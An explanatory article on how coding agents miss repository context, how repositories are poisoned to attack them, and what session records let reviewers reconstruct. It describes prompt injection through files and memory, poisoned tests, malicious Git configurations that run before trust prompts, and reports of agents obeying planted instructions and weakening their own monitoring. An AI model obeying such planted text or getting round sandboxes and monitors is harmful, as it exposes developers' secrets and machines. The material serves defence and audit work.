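| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The drop for Gemini isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other three models, new names caused a larger drop than any other single change, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

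The agents also took many extra actions, over 80% of which were for exploring the repository instead of editing or testing. In one Django task, the agent normally recognized a name in the bug report, searched for it and soon found the faulty code. With the new names, it listed folders, read tests and configuration files, and took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Memory isn't the only possible explanation for the drop. The renaming turned Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which is both unfamiliar and a worse description of what the class does, so a human developer would struggle with it too. To check whether the changes made the tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the changes. This supports the memory explanation, but a drop in the same proportion as before would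 have been only four or five issues, which could be hard to distinguish from chance.

If memory explains much of the drop, benchmarks on famous projects understate how much missing context harms an agent in a private repository like the shop's.

### Which information helps most

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach by giving an agent correct information that it would normally have to find itself, and measuring how much each kind helped. They extracted this information from the developers' real fixes and tests for 1,243 tasks. The agent could still explore the whole repository.

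| Information added to the prompt | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Places to edit | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| Functions that the fix calls | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Code that calls the faulty code or that it calls | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Tests for the requested change | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

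Tests for the requested change helped by far the most, raising success by 42 to 46 points. Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, also benefited a lot from knowing which functions to call. About 82% of the functions in this category, excluding those built into the language, came from the repository rather than outside libraries. Finding existing functions in the project therefore seems more important than looking up external documentation.

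The tests apparently helped the agent mainly by showing it exactly what the developers wanted. Issue reports are often vague, while the tests that judge the result can be very specific. Because the agent was given the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded, they might also have given away the answer. But when Li and colleagues replaced them with a description in ordinary language, without the test code, the benefit fell by only 4%.

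These requirements are hard for agents to work out alone. When Li and colleagues asked stronger models to write tests that reproduced the problem, only 20.5% of the attempts covered it fully, and another 55.5% missed some cases. Giving these imperfect tests to a weaker model still raised its success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points.

For the shop, then, finding `refunds.py` might help less than a clear statement that refunds must use the currency of the original payment. The original request, to let customers also pay in euros, included nothing about refunds.

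### Working code that breaks the rules

Contribution rules are easy to miss because the code works without them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) introduce SWE-CC, a benchmark that checks whether agents follow a project's written rules. They used a language model to extract 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 Python projects and to write a small program that checks each one. In one run, an agent fixed a Django bug and passed every test, but the test it added used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs` for checking true or false values.

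An agent often can't guess a project's rules from other projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, and Flask forbids one.

The benchmark extends the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so that the agent also has to write commits and a description of its change. Dang and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses. In one setup, the agent got links to the project's rules and an instruction to read them before starting. In the other, it got all the rules in one local file and an instruction to read that. Averages across models and harnesses were:

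| | Links to the rules | Rules in one file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent got some of the rules' text | 12.6% | 91.6% |
| Applicable rules followed | 57.0% | 65.7% |
| Tasks resolved | 82.8% | 82.3% |

When agents had only links to the rules, they tried to fetch the text in 28.9% of runs, and more than half of those attempts returned none of it. Some failed because the harness's output cap cut the page short, and others because the agent mishandled the response.

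Putting the rules in one file gave agents most of the rules they had been missing. Agents that opened the file received 99.6% of its contents on average, but they still broke about a third of the rules that applied. Missing rules are therefore a real problem, but adding them to the prompt prevented only about a fifth of the violations.

Having the file helped agents follow some types of rules more than others. In mini-SWE-agent, compliance with commit rules rose from 60% to 87% when agents had the file, so most of those violations probably came from not knowing the rule. Compliance with programming style rules rose only from 84% to 85%, presumably because models had already learned common Python style in training. For rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools were used, compliance rose only from 15% to 27%. A few of these rules require a human to certify that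 they have read the change, which an agent can't honestly do alone.

SWE-CC separates rules that agents never read from rules that they read and didn't follow, but only for groups of runs. It doesn't report whether a particular rule was still in the context window when the agent broke it. Some of the violations may also be errors by the checking programs. Two reviewers examined a sample of 150 programs, and their results suggest that about 87% of all the programs correctly represent their rule.

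In runs that fixed the bug, about half of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as committing without running the full test suite. A reviewer who saw only the finished code would miss these.

### Missed callers, duplicate functions and wrong guesses

Missing context can also produce faulty code. The most obvious defect is a caller that no longer matches the function it calls, as in the shop. Updating a library to a new version tests this on a larger scale, because the agent must find every use of the part that changed. In *BeyondSWE*, the best setup completed 48.6% of 178 such updates. Missed call sites probably caused some of the failures, but the tests don't show how many. The Django time zone bug, in which an agent fixed the code for MySQL but not for SQLite or Oracle, is a clearer case of a partial fix.

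An agent that doesn't find an existing function may write a second one. If the shop already had a function called `to_cents` that rounds amounts correctly, an agent that missed it might write its own rounding code, which would pass the tests but could later diverge from the original. Benchmarks that rely on tests won't detect this duplication, but the conditions for it are common. When Li and colleagues asked strong models to predict which functions a fix would need, the models named only 42% of those the real fix used.

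Agents also guess how an interface works. In a *BeyondSWE* task from Siphon, a Python library for downloading weather data, a web search returned general documentation but not the code the agent needed. The agent based its change on one reading of an ambiguous description, and the result was brittle. In behave-django, a testing tool, the agent looked up a newer version of Django than the project supported and wrote code that didn't fit the project's older test setup. Li and colleagues also cite Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025), who traced some agent errors, including failed imports and misused variables, to unfamiliarity with the repository.

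### Does a failed patch prove that context was missing?

Agents often fail to fix an issue even when they have the relevant code. In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent in their repair test the core code itself instead of search results, and it fixed only 59.7% of the issues, all of which other agents had already solved. Some failures may have occurred because the benchmark's core code left out something useful, but many were probably mistakes in reasoning or in writing the fix.

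An unclear request can also cause a failure. When Li and colleagues supplied all five kinds of information, the success rate was at least 97% in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark they tested. That is much higher than the 59.7% above, although the tasks and models differed. One reason may be that Li and colleagues' agent also had the tests, which showed exactly what the developers wanted. Blaming the search for a failure would be a mistake when the missing information was a requirement that nobody had written down.

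Tests can also mislead. An overly strict test can reject a reasonable solution over a detail that wasn't in the request. A weak test can accept a change whose author missed an important file or rule, as happened in the shop and in Django's `assertIs` case.

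## Attacks through repository files

Attackers can plant harmful material in a repository so that a coding agent will read or run it, which is called repository poisoning. According to Zhu and colleagues, this can reach even a careful developer if an attacker buys fake GitHub stars to make a malicious project look popular, or takes over the account of someone who maintains a trusted project.

People often call all such attacks "prompt injection", but the shop from the earlier examples could suffer three quite different ones.

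In a prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction. An attacker might add a comment to `refunds.py` telling agents to copy the shop's passwords into a log file. The comment does nothing unless an agent reads and acts on it.

If an attacker hides harmful code in `test_charge.py`, an agent that runs the tests will run that code even if it never opened the file, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone.

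A repository's configuration can start a program before the model has read anything. When a developer opens the shop's folder in a coding agent, the harness may run Git to check which files have changed, and a setting inside the folder can make Git run the attacker's program.

| | Prompt injection | Harmful code | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can plant it | Anyone whose text ends up in a file the agent reads | Anyone whose code gets into the project or a library it uses | Anyone who can change the project's settings files, or, for Git's local settings, whoever hands over the folder |
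| What the agent must do | Read the text and act on it | Run the code, for example by running the tests | Nothing, though the developer must open the folder and sometimes accept a trust prompt |
| What the trajectory shows | The text and the agent's actions | The command and its output, but not everything the code did | Usually nothing |

An attack can also combine injected text with a Git setting. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* describes a flaw in Claude Code that an attacker could exploit reliably only by using both. The attacker could then overwrite files in the user's home folder, outside the sandbox meant to contain the agent's commands. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

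### Text that the model mistakes for an instruction

A model receives the developer's request and the contents of files as text in the same prompt, so it has to determine which parts are instructions to follow. This is especially hard in a repository because an agent should follow some of what it reads there, such as the project's instruction file and probably a comment that says to regenerate a file after editing it. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would be safer but much less useful.

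MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, which contains OpenAI's record of a Codex flaw, describes an attack that takes several steps. If Codex followed instructions in an attacker's repository, it could run a file-writing Git command without asking the developer. That command could change Codex's settings, and Codex could start the attacker's program when it next loaded them. The attack failed if the model ignored the instructions or the sandbox blocked the write, which the default sandbox on macOS and Linux can do.

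### Code that runs during ordinary work

Zhu and colleagues' August 2026 study is mostly about harmful code. In 20 real repositories, they planted code that would send a file from the machine to a server they controlled. In half the cases the code was visible in a file the task involved, and in the other half that file called a script hidden deeper in the repository. They varied the task, the wording of the request, and the skills and rules the agent had. The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, with no human approving its actions.

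| Request | Attack succeeded | Agent warned about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The paper describes the gap between tasks as 4.5-fold, but these rates put the highest at about 5.3 times the lowest.

Codex almost never gave a warning in the bug-fix and feature runs, so their lower rates don't mean that it spotted the danger. The planted code was in a test file, and an agent that fixes a bug may run only a few tests.

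In the set-up runs, the code was in a build file instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent inspects a build file before using it but treats a test file as something to run. They compare two runs on axios, a JavaScript library. When asked to set up the project, Codex warned about a suspicious entry in the build file before running it. When asked to run the tests, it read the poisoned test file, ran it and kept working on the failures. This explanation is plausible, but the task and the location of the code changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

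An agent can also run poisoned code that it has never read. In test and set-up runs without extra skills or rules, attacks succeeded in 119 of 321 runs, as calculated from the published percentages. In 23 of those 119 runs, the agent hadn't read the poisoned file, so a list of the files it read would omit the source of the attack. All 63 warnings came from runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file.

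Attacks succeeded slightly less often with very short, vague requests (20.5% of runs) than with the standard wording (25.8%; p = 0.036 after adjusting for the task and the rules). This is weak evidence that wording matters, because it was one of three such comparisons.

The paper also gives two contradictory explanations for the difference. In the main results section, it says that agents with short requests explored more thoroughly and discovered the poisoned files. In the abstract and case study, it says that they did less work and so never reached the harmful code. The second explanation fits the data better. More thorough exploration should have led these agents to read the poisoned file more often and give more warnings, but they read it about as often as the other agents and gave slightly fewer warnings. In the case study, the agent with the short request ran two test commands instead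 of six and stopped before the poisoned tests.

Zhu and colleagues tested other agents, without extra skills or rules. Attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.4, 23.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5, 7.7% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The harness seems to matter a lot, since attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

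However, an agent that does less work also runs less poisoned code. In the same results, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of its tasks, OpenCode completed 20.6%, and Claude Code completed none of its 610 tasks. The zero may be a measurement error, particularly since the paper elsewhere gives 64.3% for the same Codex runs. Until someone resolves this, Claude Code's low attack rate isn't good evidence that it is safer. None of these models is among the newest as of late 2026.

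The harmful code doesn't have to be in the repository. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. Claude Code followed a project's normal set-up steps, got a routine error and ran the suggested fix, which fetched code from elsewhere and executed it. A reviewer who read every file in the repository beforehand wouldn't have found that code. The trajectory would show the command Claude Code ran, but not necessarily what it fetched.

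### Programs that start before the model reads anything

On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws, which it named GitSpawn, in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists the agents as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. The harmful program runs without any decision by the model, so these attacks involve no prompt injection.

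A repository's local configuration, stored in a hidden folder called `.git`, can specify a separate program that helps Git find changed files faster. When a coding agent opens a project, its harness usually runs Git to get the current branch and the changed files to include in the prompt. If an attacker has specified their own program in the configuration, Git runs it at that point.

According to OpenAI's record of the Codex flaw, in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), the program runs outside the sandbox, without an approval prompt and with the user's privileges. It can therefore read, change or delete the user's files. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program could run before the developer had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the developer had logged in. The flaw in goose affected its code review command. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-72718*, the program ran before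 goose contacted a model.

The trajectory wouldn't normally contain any sign of this, because it records the model's tool calls, and here the harness called Git itself.

An ordinary `git clone` doesn't copy the other repository's local configuration, so an attacker can't deliver this attack through a pull request or a public GitHub project. The victim has to receive the whole folder with `.git` included, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) notes that people do hand such folders to agents, for instance when a client sends an archive.

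OpenAI, Cursor and the makers of goose had fixed their agents by the time Manifold published. When Manifold retested on September 1, the attack still worked in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. It also still worked in Claude Code through a second route, the command that requests a code review in the cloud.

Programmers had known about this kind of flaw for years. Microsoft fixed it in the code editor VS Code in 2021, and Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the security company Sonar, later found it in Claude Code. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two rounds of fixes. Anthropic first stopped the harness from running `git status` before the trust prompt, but the harness still ran other Git commands, and one of them led to the same result through different settings. Anthropic had patched both problems by December 2025.

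The original problem returned in a June 2026 version, and Anthropic fixed it again in 2.1.196. paddo argues that it keeps returning because of how Anthropic fixes it. VS Code runs no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code instead removes dangerous settings each time it calls Git, so every new feature that uses Git needs the same protection. The cloud review command, which Anthropic added after Sonar's report, lacked this protection. paddo tested version 2.1.259 and found that the original attack route no longer worked, but didn't test the cloud review.

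Git has other settings that can start programs. OpenAI published two more Codex records on the same day as the first. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* describes a flaw involving Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at fixed points. This flaw affects only the desktop app. Researcher Satoki Tsuji had reported the other flaw on June 2, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026).

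Some dangerous settings arrive with an ordinary clone because they are in the project's own files. Nizry found that Claude Code's project settings file could start a program before the trust prompt appeared, a flaw that Anthropic has fixed. Attackers have also used such files in real attacks. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that used the configuration files of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, to start the same malicious program.

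### Planted instructions that last

If an attacker gets text into a file that the agent reads in every session, the attack can continue long after the first task. Targets include the instruction files that harnesses load automatically and the memory files in which an agent or its user keeps notes for later sessions.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested this in the workspace of an invented software engineer. They planted one of three instructions and then gave the agent an ordinary task:

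- An automatically loaded instruction file told the agent to add code that exposes the user's private key to every new Python file.
- A file of project preferences told it to install an old version of a library with known security holes.
- A file of general behaviour rules told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, in ten trials per cell. The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two GPT models in Codex.

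| Model | Expose the key | Install the unsafe library | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Exposing the key was the most obviously malicious request, and the stronger models never did it. But they usually installed the unsafe library, probably because projects often ask for a particular version of a library. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction to install the library but never ran the installation, so its 0% result doesn't indicate caution.

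With ten trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. The three instructions were also in different files, so the results don't show whether the file or the request made the difference.

Gadgil and colleagues then ran longer sequences, in which the agent did an unrelated task and then another one that could trigger the same instruction. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of the first tasks and all of the second ones. By then, the agent's code from the first task was already in the project, where it looked like an established convention and made the attack more convincing.

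A model that refuses an instruction may still leave it in the file for the next session. Opus never exposed the key in these sequences, but the planted instruction was still in the file at the end of every one. In the credit card test, it typically identified the text as a probable injection, ignored it and asked whether the user wanted it deleted. That is reasonable because the file belongs to the user, but a weaker model could later read the same file and obey the instruction. The Codex models deleted the key instruction much more often. It remained in none of GPT-5.2's sequences and 20% of GPT-5.5's.

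In one case, GPT-5.2 made things worse by copying the attacker's instruction about the unsafe library into `AGENTS.md`, which the harness always loads. The instruction had been in a file that an agent might or might not read.

All these tests began with the harmful text already in place. Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get agents to write it into their memory files by showing them untrusted material, but report only that this didn't easily work. An attacker may not need the agent to write the text, though. They describe an earlier demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious JavaScript package changed Claude Code's memory files directly. Those files were in the user's settings, not in a repository, so the attack affected every project and survived a restart of the computer. Anthropic blocked this method in Claude Code version 2.1.50.

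### Trust prompts

Many agents ask whether the developer trusts a folder before working in it. This can prevent a configuration attack only if the harness waits for the answer before it runs anything from the folder. GitSpawn got past the prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent because their harnesses didn't wait. Vulners lists another bypass, in which a crafted Git file made Claude Code treat a new folder as one the user had already trusted.

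Accepting the trust prompt can also permit more than a developer expects. Datadog Security Labs showed that once a developer had trusted a folder, the folder's settings could make both Codex and Claude Code run an attacker's program before the first request. Neither attack needed a response from the model or approval for a command.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports similar attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Anthropic declined to treat the Claude Code case as a flaw, arguing that a user who trusts a folder has consented to its full configuration. That position is consistent, but it requires developers to know what the configuration does before they accept. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* reports that an early version of the prompt didn't properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code run files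 from the folder without asking again.

Trust prompts offer little protection against poisoned tests or injected text. A developer has to trust a project's folder to have an agent work on it, and usually does so before anyone has checked every file.

### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and it works even when an attack fools the model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, an attack counted as successful only if the secret reached the researchers' server, so a sandbox that blocked the connection would have stopped the attack. Blocking all network access isn't always practical, because setting up a project often requires downloading libraries.

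Sandboxes cover the commands the agent runs, but not necessarily the harness's own background processes, which is why GitSpawn could avoid them. They also don't check the code the agent writes. When Haiku added code that exposes a private key, it made an ordinary edit to a file it was allowed to change. The harm would come later, when someone ran that file outside the sandbox.

Permissions limit what an agent can do without asking. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent starts with read-only access and asks before it edits files or runs tests. It can run certain read-only commands without asking, including `git status`. That command normally only reports on the repository, but the setting behind GitSpawn can make it start a program, so even a sensible list of safe commands can let a program run without approval.

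Zhu and colleagues didn't test human approval, and it may not help much against poisoned tests. A developer who has just asked an agent to run the tests will probably approve the command. Approval is more useful when the action doesn't fit the request, such as when an agent asked to fix a bug tries to send data to an unfamiliar address.

Some products, such as Claude Code in its Auto Mode, replace most approvals with automatic checks. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to break Auto Mode. According to paddo, Anthropic replied that Auto Mode was a convenience feature and not a security boundary. Developers who want a security boundary therefore also need a sandbox.

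### Warnings, labels and file review

Another approach is to make the model more suspicious. Zhu and colleagues gave some agents security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. These agents gave warnings in 14.8% of runs, compared with 10.1% for agents that had the same skills but no such rules. The attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, which wasn't significant. One reason is that the warnings often came during or after the attack. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness automatically stop the run when the agent gives a warning, which makes warnings much more useful.

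A harness can also mark text from files as untrusted so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions. This depends on the model handling labeled text correctly, and the label is hard to apply in a repository because some files are meant to give instructions. Stricter designs restrict what untrusted text can affect. Zhu and colleagues mention CaMeL and FIDES, which limit the actions such text can lead to, and PFI, which processes it separately.

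Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Gadgil and colleagues, studied 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). Attackers who adapted to each defence got past the defences more than 90% of the time. Neither these defences nor these results apply to attacks like GitSpawn, which finish before the model receives any text.

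Reviewing changes to instruction files, memory files and project settings can catch planted text before it affects later sessions. Review works best for files in the repository, where a pull request shows each edit, but the reviewer still has to recognise the harm. A line that asks for an old version of a library looks ordinary, and in Gadgil and colleagues' single-session tests, Opus followed it nine times out of ten. In the tenth, it identified the version's known security holes and used a safer alternative. A reviewer can check for such holes by looking up the version in a public list of vulnerabilities.

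Memory files in a user's home folder don't appear in a pull request, so someone has to inspect them on the machine. The same is true of a repository's local Git configuration, because Git doesn't track it. According to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, Manifold advises developers to check that configuration before they open a folder someone has sent them. Manifold also advises agent makers to disable the dangerous settings whenever their harness calls Git in the background.

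## What a record of the agent's work shows

To find out what an agent had in front of it when it made a change, a reviewer needs a record from the time of the run. The trajectory is a good start, but it leaves out some things a complete record would need, such as the version of the code the agent was searching. In the shop, a complete record would answer these questions:

| Part of the record | What it would settle |
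|---|---|
| Repository commit (the saved version the agent started from) | Did `refunds.py` already call `charge`? |
| Model and harness versions | Which search tools did the agent have, and how did they cut long results? |
| System prompt and tool definitions | What standing orders did the agent have about searching and testing? |
| Instruction files in force | Was the rule about whole cents in the prompt? |
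| Every query and its full result | Was `refunds.py` on the list? |
| Exact lines read | Did the agent see the negative amount? |
| Compaction summaries | What remained of `test_charge.py` at the time of the edit? |
| Subagent sessions | Did a subagent read the refund code and leave it out of its answer? |
| Edits and commands, in order | Did the agent run the tests after its last edit? |

Even the commit isn't quite enough to reconstruct the code. The developer may have had unsaved or uncommitted changes, and Git doesn't store ignored files.

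### What Claude Code keeps

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, the transcript includes anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. It can also include the system prompt, the tool definitions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, which documents a monitoring tool, recommends these transcripts as the main data source because they contain prompts, tool inputs and tool results in full.

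A reviewer who can get the local transcript could therefore use it to answer most of the questions in the table. By default, though, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. The developer can shorten that to one day, delete a project's transcripts with one command, or stop Claude Code from writing them. If a customer reports the refund bug two months after the change, the transcript will probably be gone.

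Organizations on the Claude Enterprise plan can have a second record, stored on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company builds this record from the requests that reach its models and keeps it for six years by default. It captures sessions only while the organization has the feature turned on. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* introduced the feature as a beta for compliance and security teams, so a code reviewer may not have access.

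The server transcript lasts longer than the local one but contains less. It includes the text of `CLAUDE.md` but never the system prompt, the tool definitions or the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Recupera i messaggi della sessione locale*, the Italian edition of the technical reference, lists a field for the model that produced each reply but none for the repository, the commit or the Claude Code version.

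It also cuts each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more, up to about a megabyte. At 40 characters a line, 10,000 bytes is about 250 lines, or half the length of the median needed file in Agent Retrieval Bench. A reviewer who overlooks the truncation flag could conclude that the agent saw only half of a file when it had received all of it.

When Claude Code compacts a session, the server transcript marks the point where this happened, followed by the new text sent to the model. This could show a reviewer what was still in the context window when the agent wrote a later edit. But if the organization limits how long it keeps conversations, Anthropic may withhold part of that text because it can't tell how old the earlier messages in it are.

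The server record leaves out sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, go through another cloud provider, or use certain kinds of login. It also leaves out sessions from organizations with a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts. Requesting any of these sessions returns the same "not found" error as requesting one that never existed, so a missing transcript doesn't show that nobody used the agent.

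A third option is to stream events from Claude Code to the organization's own servers through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. The stream includes folder paths, which the server transcript lacks. By default, it omits the content of tool results and includes only details such as their size and whether the call succeeded, but the organization can turn on a setting that captures the content.

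For other accounts, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a retention period of five years for people on personal plans who let the company train on their data, and 30 days for those who don't. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that some recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention and aren't available under a zero-retention agreement without special permission.

### Codex, Copilot and Cursor

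Codex also keeps a file for each session on the developer's machine. Each file contains the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and the developer's approval decisions, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026). Vaughan's *Session Management in Codex CLI* (2026) lists the details stored at the start of a session, including the working folder, the model and the Git branch. The branch name alone doesn't identify the commit, because a branch points to a new commit each time someone adds one.

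Codex writes each event to a file as it happens, so if a session crashes, the record survives up to the last completed turn. But the developer can start Codex with `--ephemeral`, which prevents it from writing the file (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Rollout Files*, 2026). Even a saved file is partly encrypted after compaction.

All of these agents, as well as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, leave some marks in the repository itself. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these marks so that researchers can find agents' work on GitHub. Copilot and Cursor often appear as co-authors of commits, and their branch names start with `copilot/` and `cursor/`.

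The marks differ a lot between products. In October 2025, GitHub searches found 2.1 million matches for branch names starting with `codex/` but only 305 for commits that credited Codex's email address. For Claude Code, they found 2.7 million matches for one of its email addresses but only about 21,000 for its branch names. Someone who looked only at commit credits would miss nearly all of Codex's work. The marks show at most that an agent was involved, and they don't record what it read.

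### Records tied to commits

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Entire, an open-source tool that links an agent's session to the commit that came out of it. Once a developer turns it on, Entire saves the session transcript to a separate branch of the repository and records which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. It supports eight agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the command-line version of Copilot. Where the agent allows it, the record also includes the transcripts of subagents. These transcripts matter because, in the paper's data, Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions.

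In the shop, a reviewer could start from the faulty line in `charge.py`, find the commit, and open the session in which the agent searched for "charge". The line-by-line credit is less helpful here because it shows who wrote a line but not what information the line was based on.

SWE-chat is a public dataset of sessions that developers recorded with Entire. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls from more than 700 repositories. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit. The rest, which the agent rewrote or the developer changed or threw away, is in the session record but not in the diff. The developers chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

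SpecStory, a similar tool, saves chat histories as text files inside the project folder. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 such sessions from 1,441 public repositories.

These records differ in who controls them:

| Record | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | Developer's machine | 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's server transcript | Anthropic's servers | Six years by default |
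| OpenTelemetry stream | Organization's own servers | The organization decides |
| Codex session file | Developer's machine | Depends on the developer |
| Entire session | Separate branch of the repository | As long as the branch exists |
| SpecStory history | Files in the project folder | As long as someone keeps the files |

### What the records miss

Some gaps in the record come from tools that run elsewhere. When an agent searches the web, Anthropic's server transcript keeps the query but replaces the results with a note that they are not shown. Running the query again may give different results. Repeating a search of a remote code index, like the one Cursor used to have, could also give different results, because the index changes with the code. A record of such a search is useful only if it includes the results the agent received.

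The model's reasoning is often missing too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 355,942 tool calls in an earlier release of SWE-chat but only 11,954 passages of reasoning, about one for every 30 calls. Many model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the harness can't save the full text.

Shell commands can also make it hard to tell which files an agent read. If an agent opens a file with a dedicated reading tool, the record normally includes the path and the lines. If it instead runs a command that joins every file in `payments/` and prints the first 200 lines, the record includes the text but doesn't show which file each line came from. Someone could match the text against the files, as long as they have the right version of the code and the lines aren't repeated elsewhere. More than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat are shell commands, though many of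 those don't read code.

Anthropic says its server transcript shows what Claude was asked to do and what it returned, not what happened on the machine. Activity that never reaches the model doesn't appear there, so an attack like GitSpawn would normally leave no trace in the transcript. Finding the harmful program requires a separate log of the processes that ran on the machine.

### Why the harness version matters

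The same model can search and edit differently after a harness update. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source harness, in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (July 2026). They ran one unchanged model on their own server, so any lasting difference between releases had to come from the harness. Each release attempted the same 50 bug fixes twice.

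The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend over time. But average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. Later releases had slightly longer starting prompts and took 18% more rounds of the loop.

Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and fixed the same share of bugs, but it used 52% more tokens and made about 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3. The project's automatic tests all passed. The update had rewritten the tools for searching files and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. After examining the code, Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increases to these two changes. Their explanation is plausible, but examining the code gives weaker evidence than testing each change separately.

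The variation in bugs fixed is weaker evidence. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that chance can't explain it, because the first and second runs had similar overall results. But when they repeated a task with the same release, the outcome changed about one time in eight. By a rough calculation, that alone could produce a gap of ten percentage points between the best and worst of 35 identical releases. The observed gap was 16 points, so the harness may account for only part of it.

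The comparison excludes version 0.0.11, which had a bug that severely restricted which tools were available. If the shop's developer had used a release like that, a reviewer might have blamed the model for missing `refunds.py` when the search tool wasn't working.

Developers often don't know which version of the agent they were running. Codex averaged about 12 releases a week over the period studied, and most of these command-line agents either update themselves or prompt the user to update. A record that names the model but not the agent version therefore omits part of what determined the agent's context.

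### Complete or merely unaltered

A digital signature shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the record was complete or accurate at that point. The signature on a log will still be valid even if the harness never logged the text of `refunds.py`.

Many secure logs use a hash chain to protect each entry. The logger computes a fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

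`fingerprint(i) = H(fingerprint(i − 1), entry(i))`

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. If someone deletes the search for "charge" from the middle of the log, the fingerprints that follow no longer match. Deleting entries from the end leaves a valid but shorter chain, so the logger also has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Neither measure reveals events that the logger never received.

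A record's reliability also depends on who can write to it. Claude Code's transcripts are ordinary files on the developer's machine, so an agent with access to the home folder could change or delete them. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had, in some cases, weakened their own safety monitoring. This is a good reason to keep records where the agent can't alter them.

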